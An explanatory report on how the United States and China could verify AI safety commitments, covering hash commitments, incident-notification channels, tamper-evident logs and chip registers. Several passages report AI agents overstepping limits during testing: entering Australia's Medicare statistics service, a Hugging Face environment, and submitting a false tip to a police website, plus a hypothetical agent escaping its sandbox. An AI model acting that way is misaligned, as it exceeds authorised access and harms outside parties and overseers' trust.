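# AI safety commitments that rival states could verify without exposing model weights

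## What would rival states check, and what do they want to keep secret?

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. In nuclear arms control, it has relied on satellites, seismometers and inspectors at missile bases. AI has no comparable system yet, although the presidents of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, now discuss AI safety.

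The policy commitments rival states might make to each other range from mild to severe. Each could promise to notify the other of serious AI incidents or to report how much computing power it has. Under stricter commitments, they could keep the training of new models below an agreed size, put those models through shared safety tests, or withhold some from release.

A safety commitment does little good if a breach would go unnoticed. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US would consider pausing frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on regardless (quoted in AI Frontiers, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), explains that a state that restrains itself alone may end up at a strategic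 disadvantage, and that for some risks its restraint would barely reduce the danger. The United Nations, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), noted that the EU, the US and China already have self-reporting requirements for AI developers, but held that these do not replace outside checks.

The most direct check would let an inspector open the model, read the training records and walk through the data centre. This would settle many questions, but it would also teach the rival how to build a better model. The declaring state, which reports on its own conduct, therefore wants a narrow inspection, while the checking state, which tests those reports, wants a broad one. In a mutual agreement each country has both roles, so each wants to see more of the other's work than it is willing to show of its own.

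### Weights, compute and hashes

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, chips run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. When someone sends the finished model a question, chips run it through the weights to produce an answer, which is called inference. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money, but copying the weights is quick and cheap. Neither government will hand over its weights for inspection because whoever has them can run the model without doing the work of training it.

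Training and inference both use compute, the calculation done by AI chips, which is counted in operations (FLOP). A chip that does 10^15 operations a second could do about 8.6 × 10^21 over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and ten thousand such chips could do 8.6 × 10^25. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of that, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A verifier who knows how many chips a state has and how long they ran can therefore calculate the largest training run the state could have done.

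A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method of making one, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of the text "hello world" begins b94d27b9, and capitalizing the H changes that to 64ec88ca. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown large file from its hash, or to find a second file with the same hash.

Suppose a state finishes training a model in March and publishes the 64-character hash of its weights file. Its rival learns nothing about the model from the hash. In September, the two sides agree to test the model in a secured room. The state brings the file, and equipment in the room computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the file is the one from March, since changing even one weight would produce a different hash. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes the same method for whole computations. The hardware produces fingerprints while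 it runs, and a data centre that both sides oversee later uses them to check whether a state has supplied the true data.

However, a hash commits a state to one file without showing that the state uses that file, so a state might publish the hash of a harmless model and run a different one. Harack therefore wants the fingerprints to come from hardware that the checking side has reason to trust. Much of the difficulty in AI verification concerns hardware for the same reason.

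### The transparency trade-off

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states need enough transparency to judge whether an adversary is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that could be exploited in a later crisis or war. An agreement needs a level of openness that allows states to verify compliance without exposing too much, and sometimes no such level exists. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to AI and notes that the problem is worst where a state cannot see enough from outside and inspectors would have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

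The 1963 nuclear test ban shows what can happen when checking compliance could expose secrets. Early that year, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the sticking point because seismologists could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. Checking would require on-site inspections, which could also let foreign inspectors see things unrelated to testing. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and the comprehensive ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year covered only tests they could monitor from a distance, leaving out underground tests because those required intrusive checking.

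Daley interprets both numbers, three and seven, as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and says neither came from a technical expert. Technical facts limited the argument but didn't settle it. For example, an explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, but how much this would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban assumed the worst and treated any remaining doubt as disqualifying, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of the deception and the consequences of being caught.

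Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so a state can count them from space. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A cluster of AI chips shares features with both. It is easier to monitor because it is a big industrial installation that draws a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve permitted research and commercial products as well as intelligence analysis and military programmes, and these uses look much alike from the outside.

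### Declared and undeclared activity

Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks. To illustrate them, suppose both states promise not to release any powerful model widely until it has passed a test for whether it helps people make biological weapons.

Two of the tasks concern declared activity, the use of compute that a state has reported. First, the checking state needs to know that the models and their outputs were produced as the declaring state claims. In the example, the tested model has to be the one that the declared training run produced and that the public is now using. Second, the checking state needs to know that the declared model has the property the agreement requires, which in the example means that it got the recorded test result.

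The other two concern chips, data centres, training or deployment that a state has left out of its reports. The checking state has to satisfy itself that known data centres are not also doing unreported work, such as serving a second, untested model, and that no hidden data centre or large, scattered collection of chips is doing such work.

It is harder to be sure that a rival has no undeclared data centres than to check the ones it has declared. Finding one hidden data centre proves a breach, but proving that there are none means accounting for every place where one might be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges, along with the tension between transparency and security.

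Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to carry out the four tasks. One is built into the chips, two use separate devices near them, and three rely on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The fullest view of what chips are used for | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
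| Network taps | Devices on the data cables record what passes between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors give an estimate of total compute, while trusted chips re-run part of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; likely needs a separate trusted cluster |
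| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through a protected, non-public channel | Simple, with precedents, and ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | A state may be able to do it alone | More hostile, and hard for third parties to confirm |

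According to Baker and colleagues, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so several together would provide considerable redundancy. This finding is about designs, and it rests on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They acknowledge that the chip and device layers can probably be circumvented until much more research is done, so it is unclear how soon those layers could be ready. The layers also seem more independent across the three groups than within them. For example, a government that can keep a few hundred engineers loyal and quiet would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, but would not affect the power meters.

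The framework deliberately covers only large-scale use of compute, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months, so that universities and small firms are not monitored. It also deliberately covers only technical rules. A state might confirm with certainty that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, or scored below a set mark on a test, and still not know whether the model is safe. Somebody has to show separately that the rule addresses the danger.

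*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also discusses how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". The Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published the paper on 24 November 2026. It distinguishes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, interviews and whistleblower programmes would count as oversight, mathematical evidence about a computation as proof, and chips and network taps as infrastructure. The paper cautions, as Baker and colleagues do, that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

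### What a check can give away

Weights are the most valuable secret in a data centre, but both governments would still reject a check that protected only the weights. Baker and colleagues count data and code as sensitive too. A rival with the training code and methods could build its own equivalent model, and might find them more useful than a copy of the weights because the methods carry over to the next model. Training data is expensive to collect and may include private or classified material. User traffic is also sensitive, because the questions that companies and government offices put to a model reveal a lot about what they are working on, and a device that records everything on a cable would record those questions.

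Other secrets belong more to the state than to the laboratory, such as the number and location of the state's chips. Daley writes that a monitor trying only to find out whether a training run stayed below a threshold could learn how fast the state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national-security work. Military uses are the most sensitive of these, and a state may prefer to keep a whole site off limits rather than explain which part it needs to protect.

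States also want to keep their level of capability secret. If two rivals learned that one was a year ahead, the leader might press its advantage and the other might drop its caution to catch up. Daley concedes that mutual monitoring appeals only to states that do not expect a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that did expect this would have no reason to take part, whatever verification technology was available.

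Harack points out that the checking state may also have to hide parts of its own test. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has seen the questions can teach the model to pass the test.

Checks differ a great deal in how much of this they expose, and a scale of four leak grades makes them easier to compare:

1. A verdict only. The checking state learns "yes" or "no" and nothing else, as when a secured room confirms that a weights file matches its published hash.
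2. Totals. The checking state learns an aggregate figure, for instance that its rival has 800,000 AI chips, without learning what any of them do.
3. Operating detail. The checking state sees how the work is organised, for example from hourly records of which clusters were busy and how much power they drew.
4. Secrets that would help copy the model. Training code and samples of training data belong here, and so, at the extreme, do the weights.

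The grade describes a single check, and this is where Harack and Daley disagree. Harack is hopeful because both sides can read every byte of a piece of software and confirm that it reveals only the result, whereas an inspector cannot forget a weapon after seeing it. One party can then run an agreed test on its private data, and the other can be certain that the right test ran on the right data. Harack's major reservation is that confidential computing, the commercial technology for this, was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

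Daley's worry would remain even if the software worked perfectly. Over time, the pattern of honest verdicts and totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is, especially once analysts combine it with satellite images, hiring and supply-chain movements. The rival can also store the answers and study them again in five years with better AI. So a grade 1 check repeated every week may drift towards grade 3. Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears such inferences releases less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt to demand more intrusive access, which renews the fear.

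These are mostly two different leaks. Harack's methods deal with what is in the data, while Daley is concerned with what a clever reader can infer from the answers. Daley proposes a remedy, "filterability", which means building the channel so that the compliance answer can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can confirm what the other side collected and kept. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can achieve this for AI data centres against a hostile state. Asking fewer questions, less often, would help in the meantime but provide less assurance.

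### The two governments in November 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little that anyone could check. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, which he calls "super intelligence". He also warned in the speech of "bad elements" that need very careful management, as IANS reported in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control, according to China's Foreign Ministry, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry said that Trump also called for cooperation, but its account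 describes no specific safety mechanism.

*US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026) presents these approaches as contrasting. They do differ, but they leave room for some agreement. A cap on the size of training runs is the sort of limit Trump says he will not allow. But an exchange of incident notices restricts nobody's research, and Trump and Xi had agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

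BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then added that "we didn't get into the definition". On 20 November, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reported Trump as saying that the two had agreed to work out joint safety measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned a further understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. Rival states can't check compliance with guardrails that haven't been defined, and the presidents' next chance to define them is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

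Bessent also discussed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China now has one more reason to keep its chip count secret, since an accurate count would show Washington how well the restrictions are working.

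## Could a state tell whether its rival reports AI incidents?

Exchanging incident notices is the mildest of the candidate commitments, and the only one the United States and China have made. They announced it at the end of Xi's state visit in September 2026. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. In the American text, the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents" instead. Both texts also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

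The difference in names may matter when someone has to decide which systems the channel covers, since "super intelligence" could mean all AI or only the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses an even looser phrase, "AI-related incidents", which could include the theft of chips.

### What the channel is for

The idea came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before the summit. He told reporters afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). On CNBC he described an emergency hotline and said he wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors (now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). In a speech on 10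 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test that went wrong, the hospital's defenders would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, warns of this kind of misreading. A prompt call from Washington might prevent retaliation, so Washington would have good reason to call even if nobody could check whether it was reporting incidents.

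A government has much less incentive to tell its rival about some incidents, such as a model deceiving its own developers or somebody stealing the weights, especially if the rival may be the thief.

### What the governments left open

In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the notices would contain. Little had changed by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

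It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, a first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the trade talks. Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed super intelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November. If that conversation was the promised round, it produced the undefined "minimum guardrails" and the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how that understanding would work. Press accounts of the summit mention no working session on the incident channel, and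 in early December there was no public sign that the channel had a contact point or a procedure.

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, a difference that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. The channel did not survive the change of US administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes its end mainly to how the US side had staffed it.

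In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, observes that China has not publicly stated specific objectives, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda.

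### Notices sent and notices withheld

Once the governments have settled the definitions, a state would have to check, roughly, that its rival sent an accurate notice of every incident of an agreed kind within the agreed time.

When a state receives notice of an AI incident from its rival, it can check the notice fairly easily. It has a dated copy of a specific account, which it can compare with its own computer logs and ask the rival about. It still needs to be careful, because a rival that had carried out a cyberattack might blame a runaway AI agent.

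A state that receives no incident notice from its rival can't tell whether there was no incident, the developer hasn't noticed one yet, or the government has decided not to report one. These cases look the same from outside until the state learns of an incident some other way, through a victim, a journalist, a spy or an employee.

A state can lower its risk of being caught by choosing which incidents to hide. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a state has ten reportable incidents in a year and hides four. If each hidden incident has a 30% chance of surfacing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one surfaces is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. That would deter many governments. But the state will hide incidents that stayed inside a laboratory, which might each have only a 5% chance of being discovered. The chance that at least one surfaces then falls to 1 − 0.95^4, or about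 19%.

A state could list the AI incidents it discovered on its own and count how many its rival also reported, but that share could be much higher than the share of all incidents that the rival reports. A rival that wants to cheat can report only the incidents it expects others to find. It could then report 90% of the incidents on the list and none of those that only it knows about.

### Fallout and rocket plumes

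Two agreements from the 1980s relied on rivals notifying each other, and in both cases outsiders could also detect the events independently. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on workers' shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. The Soviet government admitted to an accident that evening.

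The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed within five months. It applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with information that helps them limit the harm. Each party also names a contact point available around the clock. The AI channel has no public equivalent of any of these provisions.

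The convention has no inspectors to look for unreported accidents, so in practice much of the checking depends on detecting fallout. Detection can reveal that an accident went unreported, but it can't force a state to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which Masson and colleagues (2019) traced to the southern Urals in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*. Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

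In the 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Both countries already had satellites that could detect the heat of rocket engines, since each feared a surprise attack. The satellites would probably have detected an unannounced launch within minutes, so trying to hide one would have been a large risk for little benefit.

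Some AI incidents also leave evidence abroad. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. During testing, an OpenAI agent also reportedly got into an environment at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Tsinghua CISS cites this as a reason the two governments need to talk. In both cases, someone outside OpenAI owned the computers and could examine their logs.

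Those logs are weaker evidence than fallout, because an agent's traffic may pass through rented servers in several countries and may at first look like an ordinary criminal's. An incident that stays on the developer's own computers leaves no evidence abroad. The AI channel therefore resembles the nuclear agreements only for incidents that cross a border, which are also the ones a state has most reason to report.

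### Triggers, deadlines and domestic records

A precise reporting trigger would make breaches easier to prove. If the agreement says "serious incidents", a state caught withholding a report can reply that it did not consider the incident serious. A trigger such as "a model gained unauthorised access to a government computer system in the other country" would make that excuse harder to defend. But any list of specific events will miss kinds of incident that nobody has thought of, so negotiators would probably want a general clause as well, and accept that they could rarely enforce it.

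The deadline also depends on the report's purpose. A call meant to prevent retaliation has to come within hours, before the developer knows what went wrong, while a useful account of the cause may take weeks. The simplest arrangement is to require a short notice first and a fuller report later, much as the nuclear convention does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In China, cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 generally give network operators four hours to report a relatively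 major incident, but these rules cover security failures and were not written with the behaviour of AI models in mind.

Under these laws, companies must file dated incident reports or face a penalty. Someone could produce these reports in a later dispute, and an incident is harder to deny when a regulator has had a report of it since the week it happened.

Incident-reporting laws give a rival limited information. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests, so Beijing cannot read them. Washington may not see them promptly either, which limits what it could share. The law also defines incidents narrowly. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.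 An agent that strayed into a foreign statistics portal would probably not qualify. A government that wanted to hide an incident could also press its own regulator to suppress the report.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Deposited hashes can reveal whether an incident log has been lost or altered. Each developer keeps a log and regularly deposits a hash of it, a short code computed from its contents, with someone outside the country's control. The log stays secret unless there is a dispute.

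Suppose an agent at a laboratory gets out of its test environment on 3 August and submits a form on a foreign ministry's website. The engineer on duty writes, "14:20, agent in internal test submitted form on outside government site. Run stopped 14:45. Cause: web filter switched off." The logging software adds a long random number to the entry and hashes the two together. At midnight it hashes a list of all the day's hashes and sends the resulting 64 characters to a depositary, perhaps an office in a neutral country. The depositary timestamps them and gives both governments a copy.

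In November, the ministry finds the form and complains. The declaring state hands over the entry and its random number, but only the hashes of that day's other entries. The checking state repeats the calculation and gets the same 64 characters it has held since August, so it knows that the laboratory wrote these words no later than midnight on 3 August. If a manager had changed "switched off" to "failed" in October, the calculation would have produced different characters.

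Log entries are short and often predictable, so without the random number a rival could hash thousands of likely sentences until one matched. The laboratory also makes a deposit every day, even when nothing happens, so that the number of deposits does not reveal the number of incidents.

| What the declaring state does | Does the deposited log expose it? |
|---|---|
| Changes or deletes an entry later | Yes, the fingerprint no longer matches |
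| Adds an entry later with an old date | Yes, the fingerprint from that date does not cover it |
| Refuses to open an entry | The refusal is visible, but its reason may be legitimate |
| Writes a false entry on the day | Only if other evidence contradicts it |
| Never makes an entry | No |

The last row is the most serious case. If the engineer writes nothing on 3 August, the log for that day is shorter, but its hash is still valid because the hash depends only on what the laboratory wrote down.

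Automatic logging would make incidents harder to hide. If monitoring software logs each time an agent contacts an outside website, hiding an incident means interfering with the software. That probably takes more people than not reporting it, and any of them might later talk. But the rival would have to believe that the software was running and that nobody had tampered with it, and providing that assurance is much harder than depositing hashes.

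The hashing and time-stamping need only ordinary software, and two governments could start within months. They would first have to agree on what belongs in the log.

### When the developer doesn't know

The example so far assumes that somebody notices the incident on the day it happens. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. Fortune, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and The Business Times, in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026), covered the police response. The tip had been marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in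 detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The harm was small, and no sensible reporting threshold between governments would include a spam tip. The case matters for verification because the two parties best placed to notice the incident both missed it, and a foreign intelligence agency would have done no better. Anthropic ran the model and had access to its records, and the police had the tip itself, which looked like junk.

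This makes it difficult to decide when the reporting period should start. If it starts when the incident happens, an honest state with an inattentive laboratory will break the agreement without knowing it. If it starts when the developer discovers the incident, as in California, a dishonest state can always claim that it has only just found out. One compromise is to start the period at discovery but require each notice to give both dates, with the deposited log as evidence for the date of discovery. A careful liar could still avoid detection, but regular gaps of several months between the two dates would suggest that a state was either lying or monitoring poorly, and it would have to explain them.

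### What a notice gives away

An incident notice need not contain model weights, training code or training data. Even a bare notice of when an incident happened and which systems it affected would give the rival some operating detail (grade 3 on the leak scale). An opened log entry reveals more, such as the 3 August entry, which shows that the laboratory runs agents with live internet access, that somebody had switched off a web filter, and that stopping the run took 25 minutes. The deposited hashes reveal nothing about an entry until someone opens it.

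Notices also reveal capabilities. If a notice reports that an agent got through a well-defended network, the rival learns that the agent can do so, possibly before the developer has announced anything. A year of notices would show which laboratories have the most incidents and how quickly they catch them, the kind of gradual inference that worries Daley.

Safety and secrecy conflict most over when to report. A prompt notice may reveal a weakness that the recipient could exploit before the developer fixes it. The first notice should include only what the recipient needs to protect itself and avoid misreading the event, such as the time, the affected systems and a statement that the action was unintended. The developer can disclose the cause after repairing the fault. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive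 details.

The 1988 missile agreement did something similar for submarines, whose positions are among the most closely guarded military secrets. For a launch at sea, the launching state only had to name the quadrant of the ocean from which the missile would come.

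## Could a state check how many AI chips its rival has, including hidden ones?

A promise to report computing power is easier to check than a promise to report AI incidents. Chips are physical objects, and thousands of them together need a building, a power supply and a lot of cooling, whereas an incident may leave no trace outside the laboratory. A promise to report computing power would also support stricter promises, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

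Inspectors can test a list of chips that gives the site and owner of each, whereas a single figure for a country's computing power would be untestable and so of little use. By handing over the list, the state claims that every chip on it is at its listed site and that the state has no others, apart from holdings too small to count. Inspectors can check the first claim by visiting the sites, but they need indirect evidence to check the second.

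### What belongs on the list

An entry in the list might give a chip's serial number, the data centre in Guizhou where it has been since March 2026, the Chinese cloud company that owns it, and the AI laboratory in Beijing that rents it. The list needs to name owners and users because companies can rent chips in other countries.

*Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that shows how large this trade is. Aivres, a Californian server maker, belongs to the Chinese company Inspur, which is on a US trade blacklist. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, the most advanced that Nvidia then sold. Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers. If each chip costs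 perhaps $50,000, including the server, $3 billion buys about 60,000 chips.

A list of the chips in China would miss those that Chinese companies use abroad. A list of the chips that Chinese companies own might miss them too, if a foreign firm owned the servers and rented them out. The two governments would have to agree which country's total a rented chip counts toward.

### Sampling the declared chips

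*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), describes ten ways to catch a state that trains forbidden models or builds forbidden data centres. One is to give each AI chip a unique identifier so that inspectors can compare the chips in a data centre with the declared stock.

Inspectors couldn't read 800,000 serial numbers, but they can draw a few hundred at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing or swapped for something else, each draw has a 1 − f chance of turning up a chip that is in order, so n draws have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one bad entry. With 1% of the chips missing, 300 draws have about a 95% chance. They work about as well for a stock of ten million chips as for a hundred thousand.

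A state that has moved chips to a secret site might still list them at a declared site, because its rival knows from sales records that it bought them and it has to account for them.

Even 1% of the chips may be too many for inspectors to miss. One per cent of 800,000 is 8,000 chips, which could do 2 to 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, assuming 10^15 operations a second each and allowing for idle time. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. To have a 95% chance of noticing when 0.1% of the chips are missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 draws.

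The formula also assumes that inspectors sample from the whole register. If the chips are spread evenly over 40 sites and all the missing ones come from a single site, inspectors who visit 18 sites at random have only a 45% chance of visiting that one, however many chips they check at each. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A chip agreement would probably need more than that, or a way to check chips remotely.

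Even an honest state's register will contain mistakes. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, a rate equivalent to about 6% of the chips per year. Technicians remove failed chips, send some for repair and install others, and the register is updated later. If 0.5% of its entries are out of date, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them, so a single missing chip can't count as a breach. The two sides would have to agree how many errors trigger a closer inspection and how long a state has to account for a chip.

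Inspectors should also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register. This can reveal undeclared chips at a declared site, which a sample drawn from the register cannot. For equipment that stays in place, they could use numbered seals like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on containers of nuclear material, which show whether anyone has opened them. Seals suit a store of spare chips better than a working cluster, where technicians often open the cabinets.

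Inspectors need to visit at short notice, because a state that knows the date can hide chips beforehand. Chip registers and visits need no new technology, but a serial number on a label is easy to copy, so inspectors would prefer chips whose identity they can verify electronically.

### Location from signal delay

A state can partly check where a chip is without sending anyone. A computer at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message and times how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so the chip can't be farther away than the signal could travel in half that time. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 km away.

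If a chip replied to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it could not be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point. Even if the signal travelled by radio, which moves through air about 1.5 times as fast as light through fibre, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away. Detours, busy networks and deliberate delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply reveals little about its location.

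Using several computers in different places narrows the area where the chip could be, because it has to be within range of all of them. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to identify the country in most cases, but too coarse to identify the building.

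The measurement also depends on the reply coming from the chip itself, not from another machine with a copy of its secret key. It doesn't work for chips with no outside connection, which probably include many military ones.

### American law and Nvidia's software

Most of the current work on locating chips comes from American efforts to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to provide a way to tell whether the chips had ended up in a forbidden country. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called this "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately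 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm the claim.

Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", so signal timing is not mandatory. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound and would apply equally to a treaty.

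On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott's was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

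Nvidia acted first, announcing on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, so the software does not yet cover most of them, and Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date.
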